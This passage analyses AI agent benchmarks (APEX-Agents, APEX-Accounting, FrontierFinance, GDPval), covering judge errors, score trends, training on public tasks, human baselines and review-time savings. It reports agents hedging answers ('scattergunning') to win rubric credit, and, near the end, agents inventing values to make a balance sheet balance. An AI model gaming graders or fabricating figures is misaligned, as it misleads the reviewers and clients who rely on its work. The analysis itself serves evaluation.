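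The change also raised the rate of false negatives, meaning correct answers that the judge rejects, from 5.3% to 8.0%. In a test set of 354 criteria, that is at most about ten more mistakes, but the effect on Pass@1 could be much larger. If the judge made such mistakes independently on 8.0% of the criteria an agent satisfied, even a perfect agent would pass only 70% to 75% of the consulting tasks, which have 4.34 criteria on average.

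Gemini 4 Neon now scores 95.3% on those tasks, so the judge must make far fewer mistakes on that model's answers. The labelled examples probably included unusually many borderline hedges. The remaining errors may still fall mostly on models that add caveats, which would put a careful model at a disadvantage against one that gives a bare number.

Google's models hold the top two places on the revised test, and the judge now comes from another developer. This removes one doubt about the ranking, that the judge might favor its own developer's models.

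### Agents that did not check the messages

Claude Fable 5.1 led the revised leaderboard at launch with a Pass@1 of 68.6%. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model, passing 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts (Pass^4). Compared with other models with a similar Pass@1, it passed fewer tasks at least once, so its successes were concentrated on tasks it could do reliably.

The gap between Pass@4 and Pass^4 is wider on the new version than on the old one. Bennett and colleagues found that a model would sometimes search the messages and work out the relevant facts in one run, then not look for them in another. The new marking probably widened the gap too. Under the old rule, an agent could pass every time by listing both the mean and the median. It now has to choose one, and may be right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

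Models differed widely in how often they searched emails and other messages. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 93.1% of its runs, and the Claude models slightly less often. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%, despite being told in the instructions that useful information might be there.

Searching seems to have helped a lot. Bennett and colleagues report a task-level gain in Pass@1 of 24.3% for Fable 5.1 and 29.7% for Kimi K3, the largest of any model. If those are percentage points and the gain applied to every run, always checking the messages could raise Kimi K3's score by about 25 points. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because some tasks don't depend on a message, and runs that include a search may be more thorough in other ways.

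This makes the revised benchmark a better test of whether an agent can find out how colleagues want something done, which is an ordinary office skill. But an analyst who had worked at the firm for a year would already know that it uses the median, while an agent has to look it up each time.

Some models still scattergunned despite the warning. Some older models' Pass@1 scores fell by more than 20% when the new judge replaced the ordinary one, while most of the newest models lost nothing. The size of the older models' losses suggests that hedging could also have raised some scores on the original benchmark, possibly including those from January, but Mercor has not published a re-marked version of that leaderboard.

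### From 24.0% to 84.2%

The leading scores since January look like one steep climb:

| Date | Version | Leader | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% |
| May 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.6% |
| September 2026 | 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% |
| Autumn 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% |
| Late November 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.2% |

The list leaves out some leaders. Claude Opus 5, for example, took first place on the original version after Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Mercor's *Model releases*.

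Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable because Mercor changed the tasks, the instructions, the tools and the judge. Clearer tasks and working tools should raise scores, while the penalty for hedging and the extra false negatives should lower them. Bennett and colleagues say that scores rose overall.

The rise can be roughly estimated for Fable 5.1, which also led the original leaderboard just before the revision. Even a model with the top score in law, consulting and banking at that point would have had an overall score of only

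(67.9 + 67.3 + 55.7) ÷ 3 = 63.6%.

If that leaderboard included Fable 5.1, the revision therefore raised its score by at least five points without any change to the model. If the scores by job were mean scores, its Pass@1 must have risen by more. Some of the increase may be due to chance, since half the tasks had been removed.

Scores within each version are easier to interpret. The top score on the original tasks doubled between January and May, which is too large a rise to be due to chance. But Mercor had not yet discovered scattergunning, so some of the rise may be credit for hedged answers. Some of the 59.1% that Artificial Analysis reports for Qwen4 Max may be too, because its rerun uses the original tasks and judge.

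On the revised version, the top score rose by 15.6 points in less than three months, and the share of failed attempts halved from 31.4% to 15.8%. Mercor has announced no further changes to the tasks or the judge, so this rise is the best evidence that agents have improved at this kind of work. The order of the top two is less certain, because Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 4 Argon by only 1.8 points and each score has a margin of ±4.3 points.

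The best scores by job are now 95.3% in consulting (Gemini 4 Neon), 86.9% in banking (Gemini 4 Carbon) and 76.7% in law (Gemini 4 Argon). The jobs rank in the same order on Mercor's older index. The consulting tasks leave little room to measure further progress.

The law score needs some caution because most tasks on APEX-Agents 1.1 still require only a message. Mercor also runs Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks from the legal AI company Harvey that require finished documents such as memos and marked-up contracts. Gemini 4 Argon leads there too, but with a Pass@1 of only 27.4%. The two tests have different rubrics, so the gap doesn't measure the difficulty of drafting alone, but it does show that a model can pass three quarters of the law tasks on APEX-Agents and still usually fail when it has to produce complete legal documents.

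### The measure behind the leaderboard

Mercor ranks the agents by Pass@1, although it names mean score as the primary metric on its leaderboard page. Its newsletter page labels the overall scores as Pass@1 and lists Fable 5.1 at 68.6%, which matches the Pass@1 figure that Bennett and colleagues report.

The scores by job appear to be Pass@1 as well. Each job has 80 tasks, so four attempts at each would make 320 runs. Eight of Mercor's nine job scores match a whole number of passes out of 320. For example, 305 passes make 95.3%. Mean scores would match only by chance, about a third of the time. This also suggests that Mercor ran each task four times, although its methodology page lists three runs.

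The leaderboard page is also inconsistent about access to the tasks. Mercor describes the entire dataset as open source, but says further down that the full task set stays private to prevent training. Anyone who accepts the conditions can download all 240 tasks with their rubrics and reference answers, and the original 480 tasks are also public. The statement about privacy also appears on Mercor's page for the whole APEX family, where it is correct for the 400 hidden tasks of the older index, so Mercor probably copied it without checking.

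### Training on public tasks

Developers could train on the public tasks. Mercor forbids this, but the ban seems to conflict with the dataset's Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0), which normally permits any use with attribution.

In a June 2026 post that appears on Backlist's *@mercor_ai* page, Mercor said it had worked with Trajectory, a start-up that trains models on records of their own work. It reported that training connected with APEX-Agents had raised GPT-OSS-120B's pass rate on the benchmark from 5% to 25%. The model had been one of the two weakest on the January leaderboard, where 25% would have put it slightly ahead of the best.

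AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Trajectory's founder Ronak Malde, explains the general method. The model attempts a task, and a copy of it reviews the attempt using a hint, which can be a full solution. Training then moves the original model towards the copy's predictions. Malde warned that a model can learn to rely on information it won't have later. In one example, the hint revealed the answer to a mathematics problem, and the model learned to reason backwards from it.

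That risk would be serious on APEX-Agents, because the reference answers are public. Neither Mercor's post nor the account of Malde's talk states whether the model trained on the same tasks it was tested on. The rise to 25% could therefore reflect better working methods, memory of particular projects, or both.

Mercor's other training results are more informative because none of the training worlds or requests appeared in the original benchmark. After the open model Qwen3.5-397B was trained on 1,928 tasks of the kind that Mercor sells, its Pass@1 on that benchmark rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. Much of the gain remained when Mercor replaced the harness with one that had no application tools, so the model had learned more than how to use Mercor's software.

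In *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, Robinson (2026) tested whether this training also helps on other benchmarks. AC-Small is a version of the open model GLM-4.7 trained on tasks similar to those in APEX-Agents.

| Test | Measure | GLM-4.7 | AC-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor's index | Mean score | 52.5% | 58.2% |
| GDPval | Win-or-tie rate | 55.0% | 62.7% |
| Toolathalon | Score | 26.5% | 34.6% |

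The GDPval result comes from a single run, so chance could explain several points of the difference. The gain on Toolathalon, which tests multi-step work with 604 tools, is better evidence of a general improvement because it comes from three runs on a different kind of test.

On Mercor's index, AC-Small improved most in medicine and law and got slightly worse in banking, although its training included banking tasks and no medical ones. Robinson attributes the medical gain to better habits, such as keeping important details in the final answer. In one case, AC-Small specified which veins to scan and said that a colonoscopy should include biopsies, while GLM-4.7 left both out. A doctor would value those details, but the index also awards marks for mentioning particular facts, so AC-Small may partly have learned what Mercor's rubrics reward.

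There is no direct evidence that Google or Anthropic trained on the public APEX-Agents tasks. The most useful check would be a new set of private tasks, written to the same standard and marked by the same judge. A model that had memorised the public projects should do noticeably worse on the new tasks.

Mercor has done something similar for GDPval by adding 132 tasks of its own. The five leading models' mean scores are 9.5 to 17.9 points lower on this extended version than on the public tasks. Training on the public tasks could explain part of that drop, but the new tasks may also be harder. To distinguish between these explanations, Mercor would need to show that professionals find both sets equally difficult.

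## How people do on such tasks and what the scores imply for time saved

Gemini 4 Carbon, the best agent, passed 84.2% of attempts on APEX-Agents 1.1, but nobody has published a professional's Pass@1 on the same tasks, so the score doesn't show whether it outperforms bankers and lawyers. They might pass 95% of the time, which is clearly above the agent's score, or only 60%, which agents exceeded some time ago. GDPval doesn't have this problem, because its win-or-tie rate compares each model with a person.

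The reference answers on APEX-Agents can't fill the gap. They meet every criterion, but the experts who wrote them also wrote the rubrics.

### Experts who attempted APEX-Agents tasks

Vidgen and colleagues asked experts to attempt 96 of the original tasks. These experts had not written or reviewed the tasks, and their attempts tested whether the tasks were possible, the rubrics fair and the time estimates right. The attempts exposed a minor fault in the request, rubric or metadata of 10% of the tasks, and Mercor then made similar corrections across the rest of the dataset.

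The experts took 1.37 hours per task on average, against an estimate of 1.70 hours. The paper calls this an overestimate of 0.45 hours, or 33%, but its own averages give

1.70 − 1.37 = 0.33 hours

0.33 ÷ 1.37 = 24%.

The published figures fit 1.82 hours, the average estimate for all 480 tasks, so someone probably subtracted from the wrong average. If the 24% applies to the whole benchmark, a typical task takes a professional about an hour and a half.

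The paper reports how long the experts took but not how many tasks they passed. Mercor could have marked their answers with the same rubrics and judge. Even 96 attempts would have given a useful estimate, with a margin of error of about eight points if the experts had passed 80%.

### Twelve accountants and four tasks

Mercor has since published human scores for a different benchmark, *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), which has 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten simulated companies at the end of a month. Each task requires 7.5 files on average and has about 14 criteria. Claude Fable 5 did best, with a mean score of 56.4% but a Pass@1 of only 9.5%.

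In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) gave simplified versions of four tasks to 12 junior accountants. All were certified public accountants, with about five and a half years' experience on average. They had to find the right numbers in a company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

| | Accountants without AI | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | About 37% | 100% |
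| Range | 0% to about 90% | 100% on all 20 attempts |
| Time per attempt | Mostly 30 to 180 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
| Cost per criterion met | $10.35 | $0.21 |

Accuracy here seems to mean the average share of criteria met. GPT-4o scored close to zero on the same tasks, o3 scored above the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%.

The cost differs 49-fold because Claude's work was both cheaper and more accurate. If the accountants had met every criterion in the same time, each criterion would have cost about $3.83 (0.37 × $10.35), or 18 times as much as with Claude. Neither figure includes paying someone to check the answers.

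The sample is small, since twelve people and four tasks allow at most 48 attempts. The number without AI was probably lower because Mercor designed the study to measure how much AI helps accountants. Claude's 20 attempts cover the same four tasks, so they are good evidence that it does those tasks reliably but weak evidence about others. The best mean score Mercor listed for the full benchmark in November 2026 was 71.5%, so simplifying the tasks must have made them much easier for models.

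The tasks were still hard for people. Mercor's experts originally wrote them to make AI models fail, with hidden requirements that build on each other, so one overlooked number could make most of an answer wrong. The task authors expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%, and the participants did slightly better than expected. The participants had no colleagues to ask and didn't already know the company. One author told Barton that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results".

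Another check by Mercor gives more reason to doubt that 37% is a general human score. Independent experts solved 20 of the full accounting tasks from scratch, and Benchek and colleagues found that the experts' answers disagreed with the reference answers on only 3 of 276 criteria. Mercor ran the check to find faults in the tasks, so it may have excluded the experts' own mistakes before counting disagreements. If it didn't, the gap between near-perfect results on the full tasks and 37% on simplified ones is hard to explain unless the two groups differed greatly in skill, time or working conditions.

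Mercor also has an interest in the result, which makes its main customers look good. Barton acknowledges that the tasks suited AI's strengths and that the results do not make accountants replaceable. The narrow claim that a leading model beats junior accountants at finding and combining details in unfamiliar files is believable because the gap is so large.

### Financial models built by people and agents

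*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Kensho, S&P Global and MIT, compares human and AI scores on longer work. Each of its 25 tasks requires a complete financial model, such as the forecasts and debt schedule for a leveraged buyout. Experts built ten of these financial models themselves, and graders marked the experts' and AI versions with the same rubrics.

| | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
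|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Average time | 18.3 hours | 0.97 hours | 0.71 hours |
| Models quicker to rebuild than to fix | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 scored 70.9%, close to the experts' 77.2%. It beat the expert on three of the ten tasks, and with so few tasks the average difference of 6.3 points could be due to chance. The gap between the experts and Claude Opus 4.6 is less likely to be due to chance.

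None of the experts' model answers scored above 88.6%, so the experts would have failed all ten tasks under an all-or-nothing rule. These rubrics are much longer than those on APEX-Agents and cover quality as well as essentials, so the result does not predict how professionals would do there. It is still a reason not to assume that a human expert's Pass@1 is close to 100%.

### Time saved when an expert checks the work

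Patwardhan and colleagues used GDPval's results to estimate how much time a model could save. In their simplest realistic case, an expert tries the model once, reviews its deliverable and does the whole task by hand if the deliverable isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the model's running time, R is the review time, w is the model's win rate and H is the time the expert needs without AI.

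On the public tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, so M was about 4.5 minutes. With GPT-5's 39% win rate,

T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

404 ÷ 360 = 1.12.

The expert works 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5, saving 44 minutes on a job of nearly seven hours. The same method cuts the cost of the work by a factor of 1.18, although GPT-5 alone cost 1/474 as much as the expert.

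The model saves time only if w × H is greater than M + R, which gives a break-even win rate of

w = (4.5 + 109) ÷ 404 = 28%.

Using GPT-4o, which won or tied only 12.5% of the time, would have slowed the expert down, while o4-mini, at 29.1%, would have been barely worth trying.

Review time also limits the benefit of better models. Even if every deliverable were good enough, the expert would work only 404 ÷ 113.5 = 3.6 times as fast. At GPT-5.5's reported 84.9%, with the other figures unchanged, the expert would work 2.3 times as fast. Making the model run faster would save little time, because the review takes more than 20 times as long as the run.

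The expert could also keep trying the model until it succeeds. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 would then make the work 1.39 times as fast, but they assume that the model is as likely to succeed after a failure as before it. If GPT-5 fails some tasks every time, as it did on APEX-Agents, the expert could keep reviewing drafts of them without ever getting a good one. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the estimate may also be too low, since an expert can correct the request after a failure and gets quicker at reviewing.

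The 1.12 result depends on what counts as good enough. In the formula, the expert starts again whenever a professional's version would have been better, even if the model's was usable. If 82% of GPT-5's deliverables were usable, which is a generous estimate, an expert who accepted all the usable ones would work about 2.2 times as fast.

The gain also depends on H, which is based on the experts' own time estimates. If those were 24% too high, as they were in the APEX-Agents sample, the true H would be about 326 minutes and the gain would fall from 1.12 to 1.04. But estimates can also be too low, since Krumdick and colleagues found that their experts needed considerably longer than predicted.

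R has a different weakness, because it comes from graders who had a professional's deliverable to compare with the model's. Someone checking the model's work in an office would not have one. Reading a single deliverable should be quicker than comparing two, but errors may be harder to spot without a good version beside it.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the time needed to review human work and the chance that it is poor. Including either would favour the model. They also left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which would count against the model.

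### An illustration with APEX-Agents scores

Nobody has published how long a professional needs to check an agent's answer on APEX-Agents, so applying the formula requires some guesswork, and the table below is only illustrative. It uses 82 minutes (1.37 hours) as the time to do the task by hand and treats Pass@1 as the chance that the answer is usable. It leaves out the agent's running time, since the professional can do something else while waiting. The middle review time, 22 minutes, is the same share of the task time as on GDPval.

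| Assumed review time | Pass@1 of 18% | Pass@1 of 24% | Pass@1 of 84.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 1.09 times as fast | 1.17 | 3.91 |
| 22 minutes | 0.92 | 0.97 | 2.35 |
| 41 minutes | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.52 |

The January agents, which scored 18% to 24%, would have saved a little time if checking were very quick and wasted time otherwise. An agent that scores 84.2% saves time in all three cases, but how much it saves depends heavily on how long checking takes.

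The table probably understates the value of failed attempts, because a professional could often correct one figure instead of starting again. But it also assumes that the professional always gets the task right by hand and always recognises a wrong answer. It also combines a figure from the revised tasks (84.2%) with one from the original tasks (82 minutes).

### Checking an agent that chose its own sources

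The assumption that reviewers catch every wrong answer is especially doubtful on APEX-Agents. A GDPval reviewer has the request and about two reference files, so the right sources for the deliverable are fairly clear. An APEX-Agents answer may depend on any of 166 files, and the reviewer has to check the choice of files as well as the calculation. In the task about Kenvue's price-to-earnings ratio, a reviewer who only repeats the division will approve an answer that uses the wrong share price.

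A file that the agent never opened is even harder to notice. In one published APEX-Accounting task, the agent had to check whether a law firm had correctly recorded costs it paid on behalf of clients. Muse Spark 1.1 found that the ledger and the accounts both showed a balance of zero, confirmed several other totals and suggested relabelling $2,950 of transactions. It missed $23,500 in fees for contract lawyers that the firm had recorded as an expense instead of an asset.

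The agent found the bills but did not open the document saying the firm could recover them from the client. It then took the zero balance as a sign that nothing was wrong, although the balance was zero because the fees were in the wrong account. A reviewer could confirm every total in the answer and still miss the error. To find it, the reviewer would need to know that the other document exists, and by then they would have done a good part of the task.

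An agent's past performance offers only limited reassurance. Bennett and colleagues found that a model may search the messages in one run but not in the next.

Missed errors can also make an agent look more useful than it is. Suppose an agent has a Pass@1 of 24%, each answer takes 22 minutes to review, and the reviewer misses a quarter of the wrong answers. Out of 100 answers, the reviewer accepts 24 correct ones and 19 wrong ones, so 44% of the accepted work is wrong. Yet the professional seems to work 1.19 times as fast, compared with 0.97 times if the reviewer caught every error, because nobody redoes the 19 wrong answers.

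At 84.2%, the same reviewer would accept about four wrong answers in every 100, and the time saved would be about 50 minutes per task. Each undetected error would have to cost more than 21 hours of work to cancel the savings:

50.3 minutes ÷ (0.158 × 0.25) ≈ 1,270 minutes.

At 24%, the equivalent figure is only 70 minutes. A wrong valuation in a client's bid could easily do harm equivalent to more than 21 hours of work, while a wrong figure in an internal draft might do almost none. Professionals make undetected mistakes too, so only the agent's additional errors should count against it.

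In accounting, at least, errors of reasoning are more common than choosing the wrong sources. Benchek and colleagues used a model to classify 74 failures by the three best models on their benchmark. Errors of reasoning made up 59% to 79% of each model's failures, and incomplete searches and ignored instructions together made up 17% to 36%. Claude Fable 5, for example, treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. A reviewer would have to read the report to see that it gave no such permission.

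Agents can also make an answer look sounder than it is. On FrontierFinance, where agents had to find company filings themselves, Krumdick and colleagues found invented values among otherwise valid results, including some that served only to make a balance sheet balance. An automated judge did not solve the problem, because even with a detailed rubric it consistently scored the AI models' work higher than human experts did.

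The harness already records which files an agent opens. Giving reviewers that list would help them quickly notice when the agent opened an outdated valuation model. But to spot a file the agent missed, they would still have to know what else was in the folder.
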